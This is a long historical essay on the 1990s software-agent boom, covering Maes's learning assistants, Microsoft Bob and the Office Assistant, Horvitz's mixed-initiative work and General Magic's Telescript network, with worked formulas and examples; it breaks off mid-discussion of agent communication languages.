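# The 1990s software agent boom as a precedent for today's AI agents

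## What were software agents in the 1990s, and what was promised of them?

A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a user, or of another program, with some freedom to decide what to do. Researchers had worked on such programs since the 1970s. In the mid-1990s, companies and journalists began to promise agents that would sort people's mail, book their travel and do their shopping. The best-known efforts were the learning assistants that Pattie Maes and her group built at the MIT Media Lab, and Telescript, General Magic's language for writing programs that could travel across a network. Microsoft Bob, in which cartoon characters guided beginners around a home computer, was a looser example. Most of the promises went unmet. Since 2024, writers on artificial intelligence have revisited this history, some to warn about today's agents and others because they think the field has neglected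 what researchers learned in the 1990s.

No single definition won general acceptance, but many researchers could live with the one that Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, set out. They asked for four properties:

- autonomy: the program runs without the direct intervention of people and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
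- reactivity: it perceives its surroundings, which may be a user's screen or the whole internet, and responds in good time when they change;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal and does not only respond to events.

One of the scenes Wooldridge and Jennings imagined shows all four properties. A researcher is editing a file when her digital assistant interrupts to tell her that a conference has accepted her paper, having predicted that she would want to know at once. Without being prompted, it then looks into travel, consults several databases and other online sources, and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. Wooldridge and Jennings were careful not to claim that software this capable was imminent.

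The four properties were fairly easy to meet. An ordinary Unix background process could have them, and Wooldridge and Jennings suggested picturing an agent as one. Many people in artificial intelligence used the word in a stronger sense, for a system that its designers describe or build in terms of beliefs and intentions, and some designers gave their agents an animated face. In 1995, a buyer could not tell from the word "agent" which of these a product was.

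### Kinds of agent

An interface agent helps one person use an application, often by learning from what that person does. A typical example is Maes's mail program Maxims, which, according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, learned patterns in how its owner handled messages and recommended an action for each new one, such as archiving or deleting it.

A mobile agent is a running program that moves between computers with its code and current state, and continues running at its destination. In 1995 BusinessWeek gave the everyday example of an agent that would search the network for the best 30-year fixed-rate mortgage and order an application form. The example is recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of 1990s forecasts about the internet.

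A multi-agent system is a set of separately built agents that cooperate or bargain. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, by Nwana and Ndumu of British Telecom, explained the idea with a trip from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. The traveller's agent would negotiate with agents for airlines, hotels, railways and car-hire firms, each trying to make money for its owner. Together they would produce an itinerary that none could have arranged alone.

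An LLM agent is a present-day agent in which a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, chooses the steps and uses software tools to carry them out. The term describes what makes the decisions, not where the program runs or whom it serves, so an LLM agent may work for one person or alongside other agents.

### From a promotional film to the reappraisals

- 1987: Apple presented *Knowledge Navigator*, a staged film about a computer of the future. A professor comes home and talks to a bow-tied butler on the screen of a tablet, who announces his calls and helps him compile data on deforestation in the Amazon.
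- 1990: Former Apple employees founded General Magic, which later took on AT&T, Motorola, Sony and other large companies as partners.
- July 1994: Communications of the ACM (1994), a leading computer science magazine, ran an issue on agents. Its fifteen pieces included an article by Maes, "Agents that reduce work and information overload", and a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.
- 1994: The British consultancy Ovum published a market report under the title *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software*.
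- 1995: Microsoft released Bob.
- 1999: Nwana and Ndumu published a self-described "rather gloomy" assessment of progress in multi-agent systems. In the same year Bradshaw, Greaves and colleagues, in *Agents for the Masses?*, called the uptake of agent research in working systems "glacially slow", although the field had never had more energy.

Nwana and Ndumu date the craze to 1994 and say it was no coincidence that the web took off at the same time. Agents were meant to solve a problem that came with the web, which was the difficulty of finding things online. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (May 1995), Etzioni and Weld cited an estimate that more than 30 million people had access to the internet on any given day. Search services matched keywords and returned many false hits, which multiplied as the web grew. Etzioni and Weld thought it would be difficult to find a reliable Chicago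 florist or the White House fax number that way.

The standard way of using a computer, direct manipulation, also seemed to have reached its limit. The user acts on visible objects, by clicking on an icon or dragging a file, and sees each result at once. Every task requires at least one action from the user. That is no burden when the task is to print a document, but Etzioni and Weld argued that the method could not scale to searching a massive network. They quoted the computing pioneer Alan Kay, who had written that nobody wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks. Delegating such work to software agents seemed to be the solution.

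The internet also posed a problem for programmers that Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Applying Agent Technology*, called openness. Different people had built the parts of the network by different methods, and the parts kept changing, so a designer could not list in advance everything a program would have to deal with. Jennings and Wooldridge concluded, on engineering grounds, that programs had to work out how to deal with each other as they ran, by negotiation if necessary.

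### The promises

Some of the enthusiasts' claims were too vague to test, but Maes gave a timeframe. In a 1995 Wired interview with Scott Berkun, a usability specialist at Microsoft, she said of her mail system becoming a product, "I suspect in the next two years," according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu judged that nobody had yet proved, even in a demonstration, her original idea of an assistant that learns by looking over the user's shoulder in any working environment.

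Maes made a larger claim in the same interview. She said people would soon find the complexity of the online world impossible to deal with, if they did not already, and she was convinced that "the only solution" was to have agents manage it for them. She did not think better interfaces would solve the problem, as the Elon/Pew Predictions Database also records. She was right about the flood of information. Her claim that agents were the only solution has held up less well, because for many years most people coped with the web through an interface, typing words into a search box and reading a list of links. Her defenders can reply that search engines were themselves agents. Etzioni and Weld counted Lycos, WebCrawler and InfoSeek, the search services of the day, as the most popular agents on the web, since each scanned over a million documents on its own. By that definition, agents did rescue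 people from the overload. But Maes had described "alter egos" that would know what each of us is interested in, and the search services of 1995 had no information about the person using them.

*Make way for intelligent agents*, an article by Fisher for business readers, made bolder claims to managers. It described a "quiet army of efficient workaholics" who would never ask for a day off or a paycheck. Fisher expected agents to replace office workers who shuffle data as surely as robots had replaced workers on assembly lines. He conceded that agents that learn were still confined to the laboratory, but said commercial versions could appear within a year or two. Travel was the favourite example for the general public. A 1996 New York Times feature, reprinted in part in The History of the Web's *AI History rhymes*, follows an agent that has found the cheapest fare to Boston, reserved an aisle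 seat and ordered a vegetarian meal. The agent then picks three small Italian restaurants by consulting the preferences of people with similar tastes.

Ovum predicted that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000, according to Wooldridge and Jennings, who took the figure from a 1994 article rather than from Ovum's report. In another paper from the same period, they cited a different forecast, from an unnamed British market researcher, of growth from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion by 2000, or about seventyfold. Nwana and Ndumu later wrote that Ovum had "wildly speculated", but it is hard to see how any forecaster could have avoided speculation, since the size of the market depended on which programs counted as agents. The total might be large if search engines were included, but would be small otherwise.

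Ovum still believed in agents and turned to their use in online shopping. Its 300-page report of April 1997, priced at $2,220, presented them as a catalyst for commerce on the web. According to the summary UMBC (1997) posted on its agent news pages, personal agents would help buyers customise the products they see, while other agents would help suppliers target their marketing. Ovum also warned that buyers' agents might leave price as the only difference between products, and that suppliers' agents threatened privacy.

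### Doubts at the time

In 1994, before the failures, Steve Steinberg put intelligent agents on Wired's "Hype List", a column about overpromoted technology. He wrote that the idea had last peaked after a promotional video from Apple, and he blamed General Magic and Telescript for its return. He called the idea of an agent that takes over tedious work "incredibly seductive", and therefore dangerous to promote. As a precedent, he cited the database companies that advertised "natural-language" interfaces in the 1980s. Customers expected far too much of them, and the label proved "the kiss of death". In the passage kept by the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he wrote that selling a product as an intelligent agent "risks far greater customer disappointment". This warning about marketing would apply even to a useful program if the name led customers to expect more than the program could do.

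Writing for The Economist in the same year, David Bennahum noted that General Magic called its agents intelligent, and said that anything in computing called intelligent is by definition not. He also remarked that an agent looks disconcertingly like a virus, because both do things on other people's computers that the owners may not want (Elon/Pew Predictions Database).

The most thorough attack came from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality. His *Agents of Alienation* called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil". He had practical objections, including that an agent would hold a cartoon version of its owner's interests and show the owner a cartoon version of the world, and that advertisers would learn to bribe or hack agents. But his main argument was psychological. He held that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the mind of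 the user, who defers to the program because it is supposed to be smart and gradually limits himself to the categories it can represent. In his view, letting the user inspect and edit the program's picture of him would remove the harm, but would also make the program a tool rather than an agent. The commercial failures that followed do not prove Lanier right, because he objected to the very idea of agents, however well they worked. He complained that some of his audience kept taking him to mean only that agents were not good enough yet.

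People in the field often made more careful claims than the advertising did. Maes acknowledged in 1995 that software agents were not very intelligent yet and that the useful ones had a single area of expertise. Etzioni and Weld, who were building their own agent, called it "fiction" that General Magic's agents already roamed the internet. They also predicted that Bob would become extinct for the same reason consumers had rejected talking cars. Jennings and Wooldridge warned that agents were no panacea, because other techniques could have handled most of the existing applications, in some cases better.

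### One word for many products

Wooldridge and Jennings had feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and it more or less did. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, complained that overuse of the word hid a thoroughly mixed body of research. At one end of the range of systems called agents, Jennings and Wooldridge mention the TipWizard, a feature of Microsoft's Excel 5 spreadsheet that gave users advice. At the other end is ARCHON, a project that made stand-alone expert systems (programs that encode specialist knowledge) work together.

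The decade therefore had no single result, but some of the more mundane products worked. Hewlett-Packard used agents from a company called Edify to run the quarterly pay review for 11,000 field employees under 1,600 managers. The old process took four weeks, three of them spent generating paper forms and chasing approvals. With agents sending out electronic forms and entering the answers in the personnel database, collecting the data took one week. Fisher, who describes the case, notes that it didn't involve the internet, electronic commerce or learning, which were most of what had made agents famous.

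Multi-agent systems did worse outside the laboratory. Nwana and Ndumu could find hardly any in real use by 1999 beyond work like ARCHON, which they thought had succeeded because it addressed a real problem. OASIS, an air-traffic control system built from agents, also addressed a real problem, but its backers dropped it after it reached field tests at Sydney airport, partly because of politics and the difficulty of fitting it to older systems.

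At least one forecast came true almost exactly. In 1995 Etzioni and Weld expected that within two years a new kind of program would choose among the existing search indexes and prune the results. Such programs, called meta-search engines, did appear, and people used them. Nwana and Ndumu mention one, Metacrawler, but only to say that unless it counts as an information agent, the field was "still well away" from delivering what was promised.

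## How well did the personal assistants of the Media Lab and Microsoft work?

The Media Lab's assistants learned to predict what simulated users would do, but by 1999 nobody had shown that such programs saved real people much work. Microsoft's assistants went on sale and annoyed many of the people who tried them. The company withdrew the first, Bob, after about a year, and later shipped its successor, the Office Assistant, turned off by default.

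### How the Media Lab's assistant learned

In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok described an assistant that starts out knowing almost nothing about its user and learns by watching. They wanted to avoid two older methods. In one, users wrote the program's rules themselves and had to revise them whenever their habits changed. In the other, programmers entered a large stock of knowledge about the application and its users in advance, and the program could not adapt afterwards. Maes and Kozierok expected learning by watching to work only if users repeated their actions a great deal and habits differed from user to user, since programmers could build in a habit that everyone shared.

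They built one assistant for email and another for scheduling meetings. The email version worked as follows:

1. The program stores each situation together with the action the user took. A situation is a list of features that the programmers chose, such as the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied.
2. When a new message arrives, the program measures its distance from every stored situation. It adds up the differences feature by feature and gives more weight to features that have gone with particular actions in the past. If the user always files messages from one sender in the same folder, the sender counts for a lot.
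3. The program takes the closest situations, for example the closest five, and scores each action that occurs among them. The action with the highest score is its prediction.
4. It calculates its confidence in the prediction.
5. It compares the confidence with two thresholds that the user has set. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it offers a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report. The user can set a higher threshold for actions that are hard to undo.

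The two formulas, as reconstructed from Maes and Kozierok's definitions of the terms, are:

score of an action = Σ 1/d

confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/N

In the score, d is the distance to each of the closest situations in which the user took that action. In the confidence formula, N is the number of situations the program considers, d₁ is the distance to the closest situation with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of situations with that action within a fixed maximum distance. The corresponding figures for all other actions are d₂ and n₂. A negative result counts as zero.

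Suppose N is 5 and the maximum distance is 0.9. The user filed four of the five most similar messages, at distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and deleted one, at 0.5. Filing scores 1/0.3 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.6 + 1/1.0 = 8.5, and deleting scores 1/0.5 = 2, so the program predicts filing. The filed message at 1.0 is beyond the maximum distance, which leaves n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 1. The confidence is [1 − (0.3/3) ÷ (0.5/1)] × 4/5 = 0.64. With a tell-me threshold of 0.5 and a do-it threshold of 0.8, the program would suggest filing the message and wait for an answer.

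The formula does not guarantee that predictions scored 0.64 are right 64% of the time, so users need to see the program's record before they can choose sensible thresholds. Maes and Kozierok proposed showing them a graph of the program's past predictions, right and wrong.

The program also learned from its mistakes by storing the correct action as a new example. Users could train it directly by making up a message from a certain sender and dragging it into a folder. Because the program kept individual cases instead of reducing them to rules, it could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar past messages. Maes and Kozierok thought people would come to trust an assistant that explained its suggestions this way and took on work gradually.

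Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling assistants on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. But the users in these tests were simulated. They were only starting to try the scheduling assistant on people in their own office, and they expected it to learn more slowly there because real people are inconsistent. They had also written the email and calendar programs from scratch so the assistants would be easy to connect. Connecting them to commercial software of the time would have been harder.

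### A calendar assistant from Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon's calendar assistant, CAP, suggested details of meetings, such as their location and length. Maes and Kozierok thought their own scheduling assistant had two advantages over CAP. It used the details of individual past cases, while CAP relied on general rules, and it could estimate how good each suggestion was. However, it needed more computing time for each prediction.

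A program that can estimate the quality of its suggestions can withhold the doubtful ones, but it then helps less often. Suppose a calendar assistant makes suggestions for 99 out of 100 decisions, and 51 are right and 48 wrong. Suppose also that when it shows only the suggestions it rates highly, 25 are right and 7 wrong, and the user has to make the other 68 decisions alone.

Which policy is better depends on how much trouble a wrong suggestion causes. If each right suggestion is worth one unit of saved effort, the net benefit over 100 decisions is:

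| Cost of a wrong suggestion | Advice almost every time | Advice only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39 | 23 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | −141 | −3 |

Constant advice is better as long as a mistake does less than about 0.63 units of harm. Above that, selective advice is better, and above about 3.6 units the user would be better off with no advice. A wrong meeting room in a form takes a moment to correct, so constant advice might be fine. If the program sent invitations without asking, even 7 mistakes in 32 would probably be too many.

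Even a correct suggestion may save the user very little time. Tom Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 1994 that no one had yet shown whether what systems like CAP learned could significantly reduce their users' workload. Five years later, Nwana and Ndumu quoted the remark and said the question was still open.

### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term direct manipulation, thought designers should not build such assistants at all. He and Maes debated this at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

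Shneiderman wanted to put far more information on the screen and let people explore it. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Unexpected lines in the plot looked like a software bug, but they represented young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the human eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

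His objections to agents concerned three things:

- Predictability: People need to know what their actions will produce. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what the systems will do, even when these could help.
- Control: Users should feel that they did the job themselves, and they should be able to see and change what the software is doing.
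- Responsibility: Calling software intelligent and autonomous encourages people to blame the computer, when the cause of a failure is a programmer or an operator.

Maes replied that Shneiderman's methods suited trained professionals with well-organised data, whereas the web was unstructured and kept changing, and many of its users had little training. She argued that people who have too much to do have to delegate, and that they would not want to do some tasks even with a perfect interface. She would not fix her own car however easy it was, and she didn't mind leaving it to a mechanic if the result was satisfactory. On predictability, she said she had deliberately chosen applications in which errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages. She agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents but thought this applied to all software.

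An accident at the second debate illustrated Shneiderman's point about control. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. The colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was often the poster behind the speakers.

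By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than its title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that her field had learned "the hard way" to pay attention to users' understanding and control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt below the surface, as a car engine does, if it still responded predictably to the user. That concession doesn't fully cover the Media Lab's assistant, whose visible behaviour was supposed to change as it learned. The two thresholds are a better answer to Shneiderman, because they let the user decide which actions the program may take alone.

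### Deciding when to interrupt

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine the two styles. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles, including that a program should consider the user's attention, ask when it is uncertain and be easy to dismiss. He illustrated them with Lookout, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. His team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

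Lookout could act, ask the user or do nothing. Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an action benefits the user by b if the user wants it and harms the user by c if not. If p is the probability that the user wants it, acting is better than doing nothing when p is greater than c/(b + c). If b is 1 and c is 3, the program should act only if p is above 0.75.

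Asking a question usually gains less than acting if the guess is right, but it also loses less if the guess is wrong. If asking gains 0.6 and loses 0.2, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.875, and act above that. Maes and Kozierok's assistant also had two thresholds, but here they follow from estimates of gains and losses. They can also change with the situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold should rise.

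Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If Lookout could not determine the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because his team had found that people wanted time to read them first. Users could still operate the calendar by hand or start Lookout by clicking on an icon. But someone had to put numbers on how bad each mistake would be. Horvitz supplied default values and let users change them, but the calculation still depended on the accuracy of those estimates.

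### Microsoft Bob

Microsoft Bob had cartoon characters but little of this machinery. It was a set of eight home programs, including a letter writer, a calendar and a chequebook, which users opened by clicking on objects in a picture of a room. A guide, by default a dog named Rover, gave instructions in speech balloons. Users could choose other guides, and Winograd notes in *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob* that the wording of messages changed to suit the character. A rabbit would gently suggest saving a file, while a parrot would squawk that the user had forgotten to.

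The designers drew on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who had found that people treat computers socially even when they know that computers are machines. *Bob and Beyond* (Trower 2010), an account by a former Microsoft designer, describes one of the experiments. People completed a survey on a computer and then rated the experience, either on the same computer or on a different one. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, just as people are kinder when they evaluate someone face to face. The experiment supports the claim that social habits carry over to machines, but it does not show that a cartoon character makes a program easier to use.

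Bill Gates presented Bob in January 1995, and it went on sale on March 31 for $99. It was meant for beginners, but according to Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010), it needed a 486 processor and 8 megabytes of memory, twice what a typical home computer had. The research firm PC Data put total sales at around 58,000 copies, while Windows 95 sold about 2.75 million retail copies in its first month. Microsoft gave up on Bob in early 1996.

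Gates later blamed Bob's hardware requirements, which must have reduced sales but do not explain why most reviewers who had a suitable computer disliked it. Magid (1995), in *Review of Microsoft Bob from 1995*, found it friendlier than other software but not necessarily easier to use. He had to hold down a key to learn what the objects in the room were for, and he could use only one of the programs at a time. Trower, who had warned Gates about the design before the launch, says many users found it condescending. Bob also could not help users with tasks that only Windows could do. Technologizer points out that by 2010 even a cheap laptop could have run such characters, yet no major company was offering them.

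Bob was barely an agent in Maes's sense. In the 1997 debate, she defined a software agent as personalised, proactive, long-running and able to adapt as the user's interests change. Bob's guides made unprompted remarks, but the user picked their personalities from a menu, and their responses to the same input varied only in wording and animation. Maes also said that most agents had no face. Bob's failure is evidence against cartoon guides, at least childish ones, but it is very little evidence about assistants that learn.

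### The Office Assistant

Microsoft reused Bob's code for the Office Assistant, which came with Office 97 and appeared as an animated paper clip unless the user chose another character. Horvitz and colleagues report in *The Lumiere Project* (1998) that the Assistant was based on their prototypes, which estimated users' goals from their actions and questions. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, explains in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy* that his team wanted to replace the office "guru", the colleague everyone asks for help. The Assistant accepted questions in ordinary language and used the user's last few minutes of activity to guess what help might be useful.

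Guessing what users needed was the hardest part. Sinofsky writes that Office had too many commands, and too many decisions to make at any moment, for the technology to be truly helpful. Trower recalls that the Assistant appeared uninvited, and kept appearing after users had dismissed it. Most of the Assistant's characters also did a little dance when a user saved a file.

The Assistant's best-known intervention was to remark, when someone typed "Dear", a name and a return, that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Sinofsky calls this "really the mistake", and says accepting the offer opened a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. In Horvitz's terms, the probability was high enough, since the user usually was writing a letter, but the help was worth almost nothing to someone who had already begun. As the benefit b approaches zero, the threshold c/(b + c) approaches 1, and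 the program should not offer help, however high the probability.

A Microsoft researcher who had contributed to the Assistant later told The Economist that the Office team hadn't used enough of the technology, which Sinofsky resented. Better inference might have prevented some of the interruptions, but it would not have made the letter prompt useful or stopped the dancing. Sinofsky says that people in early tests often praised the Assistant. A short test may not have shown how irritating the same joke becomes after several months. Microsoft stopped enabling the Assistant by default on April 11, 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

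### From personal assistants to recommendations

Nwana and Ndumu wrote in 1999 that researchers had "quietly dropped" the strong version of Maes's promise, an assistant that learns by watching the user. They argued that a simple task hardly justifies building a program that models the user, while a complicated one requires the program to have a deep understanding of both the task and the person, which nobody knew how to give it. They also cited their own annoyance with "Bob/paper clip" as a reason to doubt that people need such assistants, but this argument is weaker because Bob never learned anything about them.

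A weaker version of the personal assistant replaced the original idea. The program started with a profile of the user's interests and worked only on the web. Nwana and Ndumu agreed that demonstrations had shown that this version could work, with agents that recommended films, helped people buy CDs and books, or introduced people with shared interests.

The best-known example was Firefly, from a company that Maes co-founded as Agents, Inc. It suggested entertainment by collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on the ratings of people with similar tastes. This resembles the email assistant's nearest-case method but compares people instead of situations, so it can draw on thousands of users without waiting for one person to repeat an action. Mistakes also do little harm, because a user can ignore a bad film recommendation.

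Shneiderman praised Firefly in the 1997 debate and expected collaborative filtering to become important in many fields. He also said he had searched its website for agents and found the word only in the company's former name. Maes answered that an agent was still monitoring preferences and making suggestions there, and that the most successful agents were "pretty much invisible". Online shops and streaming services now routinely use collaborative filtering, but they call the results recommendations.

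## Why did General Magic's network of travelling agents fail?

Unlike Firefly's software, which stayed on Firefly's own website, General Magic's agents were meant to travel to shops' computers and do business there while their owners were offline. The company's programming language, Telescript, worked, but the agents had almost nowhere to go. Only one commercial service ran them, and it lasted less than two years. By the time it closed, businesses and customers were moving to the web.

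### Sending a program instead of commands

Telescript's designer, Jim White, wanted to replace the remote procedure call, in which one computer sends another a request to carry out an operation and the other sends back a response. In Pen-Based Computing's *Executive View* (1994), he recalled developing this method at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1970s, before it had that name. He got the new idea from PostScript, a language in which a computer sends a printer a program for drawing the page. He wondered whether a network could run programs too, instead of only carrying data.

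*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) compares remote calls with Telescript using the example of a user who wants to delete all files at least two months old from a server. Suppose the server can only list its files or delete a single file. With remote calls, the user's computer requests the list, works out which files are old enough and sends a separate request to delete each one. Every request gets a response, so deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 files. With Telescript, the user's computer sends one message containing a program and its data, and the program finds and deletes the old files on the server. This takes one message for any number of files, or two if the program reports back to the user.

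White expected the saving to matter most on slow or expensive networks, and for home computers that shared the family's telephone line. A user could connect, send an agent, hang up and collect the result later.

He also saw a strategic advantage in agents. Many new applications needed a part that ran on a server, and no subscriber could persuade a company like America Online to install one. If servers accepted agents, an application could send its server part as an agent, and outside developers could build on a public network as freely as they did on personal computers.

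How many messages an agent saves depends on which commands the server offers. If the server's owner adds a command that deletes all files older than a given date, a remote call needs only two messages. Agents were therefore most useful when users wanted something the server's owner had not provided.

### How a shopping agent travelled

Telescript treated a network as a collection of places, each of which offered a service to visiting agents. White's programming example was an agent that watches a price at a warehouse:

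1. The client gives the agent the name of a product and the highest acceptable price. The agent records its starting address so that it can return.
2. The agent executes the "go" instruction. This requires a ticket, which specifies the destination and can also specify the means of travel and a deadline. The system sends the program and its current state to the warehouse, where the program continues with its next instruction. If the trip fails, the agent has to handle the error.
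3. The agent looks up the price in the warehouse's catalogue, which it can read but not change.
4. If the price is too high, the agent waits. The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month and notifies the agents present. If the product costs $100 and the client will pay $90, the agent waits for the third cut, which brings the price to $85.74.
5. The agent goes home and executes the "meet" instruction, with a petition that names its client. A meeting lets two agents in the same place call each other's procedures, and the client uses it to collect the price.

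The agent in this example only reports a price. To buy theatre tickets, an agent would go to a ticket place and meet the agent permanently located there.

Server owners needed protection from other people's programs. In Telescript, every agent and place had an authority, the person or organisation it represented. Places were grouped into regions, each on computers run by one operator. When an agent entered a region, the system verified its authority, using cryptography if necessary. Agents could not hide or falsify their authority, so a shop could find out whom to bill.

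Permits could control which instructions an agent was allowed to use, such as the one for creating more agents, and could cap its lifetime, size and amount of computation. The agent's owner, the region and the place could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If the owner allowed 1,000 units of computation, the region 500 and the place 300, the agent could use 300 there. The system destroyed agents that tried to exceed a cap. White's shopping agent therefore limited itself to 90% of its allowance while shopping, so that it could still return home.

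These rules protected computers from runaway programs and gave sellers some protection against fraud, but an agent could obey all three permits and still make a bad decision for its user, such as buying the wrong thing.

### PersonaLink and the Magic Link

General Magic planned for other companies to run the network, and AT&T, one of its sixteen partners, agreed to build the first service, PersonaLink. General Magic promised agents for tasks from sorting mail to shopping in its launch announcement, *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994). In *General Magic Unveils Magic Cap OS*, a report for the microprocessor industry, Slater wrote that Telescript was "all but assured a pervasive role" because nothing else let such applications run across different kinds of device. He also noted that Microsoft had not licensed Telescript and preferred to put the intelligence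 in users' own devices.

PersonaLink opened on September 28, 1994. At first, the only device that could use it fully was Sony's Magic Link, a handheld computer that ran General Magic's operating system, Magic Cap. Pen-Based Computing reported that the Magic Link had a list price of $955. It reached the shops two years late, according to Coates and Rachleff's *General Magic* (2007). Motorola's Envoy followed.

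AT&T's PersonaLink service initially cost $9.95 a month. Pen-Based Computing's *AT&T PersonaLink Delivers Some Magic* (1994) reports that subscribers could set rules for forwarding or discarding messages, send an agent to look up another subscriber's address, and install software that arrived by mail. AT&T was still planning the shopping mall and expected travel booking to come later.

General Magic acknowledged these limits when it went public in early 1995. Its prospectus, which Slater quoted, said that PersonaLink consisted mainly of email and that sales of the first devices "will not be significant". The shares still opened at $32, against an offer price of $14, as co-founder Marc Porat recalls in BrandKnew's oral history, *What Happened to General Magic?*

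The available sales figures come from later accounts. Another co-founder, Andy Hertzfeld, remembers in the same oral history that Sony sold about 15,000 of its first devices, when the company had hoped for 100,000. *The iPhone That Never Was*, an account of the collapse, gives 3,000 in six months, many of them to friends and family. The two figures may cover different periods. By either figure, very few people could have sent an agent.

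By April 1996, PersonaLink was still the only commercial online service using Telescript and had attracted little business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). In July, AT&T announced that it would close the service on August 30 as part of a shift from proprietary networks to the internet (AT&T, 1996). General Magic turned to voice software and lasted another six years. In September 2002, it announced that it had found neither new financing nor a merger partner and would cease operations (General Magic, 2002). The company's closure is only weak evidence about agents, because it had long since changed its business.

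### Which explanations hold up?

The devices were a problem. In the oral history, former employees describe the Magic Link as too large and too expensive, with poor battery life. It also had to be plugged into a telephone socket to communicate. The company was designing for an ordinary customer it called "Joe Sixpack", who did not yet have email. These problems explain why PersonaLink had few subscribers, but not why Telescript failed to spread to other networks.

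Dependence on the telephone companies better explains the shortage of places for agents to visit. White's plan relied on outside developers, but he admitted in Pen-Based Computing's *Speaking With General Magic's Jim White* (1995) that until October 1995 only telephone companies could get the technical details of how to program agents. Even the team that built PersonaLink had lacked proper tools for finding errors in a program as it moved between machines. White suspected that outsiders could not have built Telescript applications successfully before General Magic released such tools.

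The web then removed AT&T's reason to continue. A business could open a shop on its own server without asking an online service for permission, which gave developers much of the freedom White had wanted for them. The Dutch telephone company PTT Telecom drew the same conclusion as AT&T after studying General Magic's software at the request of Philips. The trade paper Computable reported that PTT Telecom saw no market for the software because demand was moving towards internet standards.

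White replied in the December 1995 interview that the web was "way too passive" because people got value from it only while browsing. He wanted website owners to install Telescript so that agents could wait on their sites and email users when something changed. General Magic had put its software and documentation online that Halloween, and White thought even half a dozen participating sites would be useful.

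The company was also developing tools that would let agents read pages on sites without Telescript, using the web's ordinary protocol. These tools would have spared the company from persuading every site owner to adopt Telescript, but they also weakened the case for agents that travel. A program that can fetch pages from a distance can do the same monitoring from any server that is always online.

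Cheaper and faster connections further weakened the case for mobile agents. Sending 102 messages one after another takes 51 seconds if each takes half a second, but about two seconds if each takes 20 milliseconds. Few users would notice the difference between two seconds and the time for a single message. But most homes still used dial-up connections in 1996, so this explains why mobile agents became less attractive later, not why PersonaLink closed.

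White also pointed out that agents could not understand the text on web pages, a problem that no change in General Magic's business strategy could fix. A person who sees the words "War and Peace" on a web page recognises the title of a book, but an agent "has no clue". For the same reason, an agent could not check whether a hundred websites sold a certain product below a certain price.

### Six obstacles to an automated trip

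Opening the network would therefore not have been enough. Other researchers ran into the same difficulty with agents that did not travel. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu used their example of an agent that arranges a transatlantic trip to list what was still missing. They knew the practical problems well from building a prototype travel assistant at British Telecom, but they warned that some of their views were not widely accepted.

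The traveller's agent first had to find the airline. It could search a directory of services, similar to the yellow pages, and then look up the airline's network address in a second directory. But people had to compile and update these directories, mostly by hand. Nwana and Ndumu wanted agents that could discover cheaper suppliers for themselves and notice when an old source had become unreliable, but had seen "precious little work" on this.

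The two agents then had to communicate. The internet could already carry their messages, but the agents also needed a common format for them. Web pages were a poor substitute because they mixed information with instructions for displaying it. A program could be set up to find the fare on a page, but it had to be set up again whenever the page's layout changed.

Researchers had designed agent communication languages for this purpose. The two main ones were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA ACL, from the standards body the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both drew on speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as asking or promising. Each message has a type, such as "ask" or "tell", that expresses the sender's purpose, and content that is usually written in a separate language. The traveller's agent could send an "ask" message containing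 a query about seats to Boston on a certain day.

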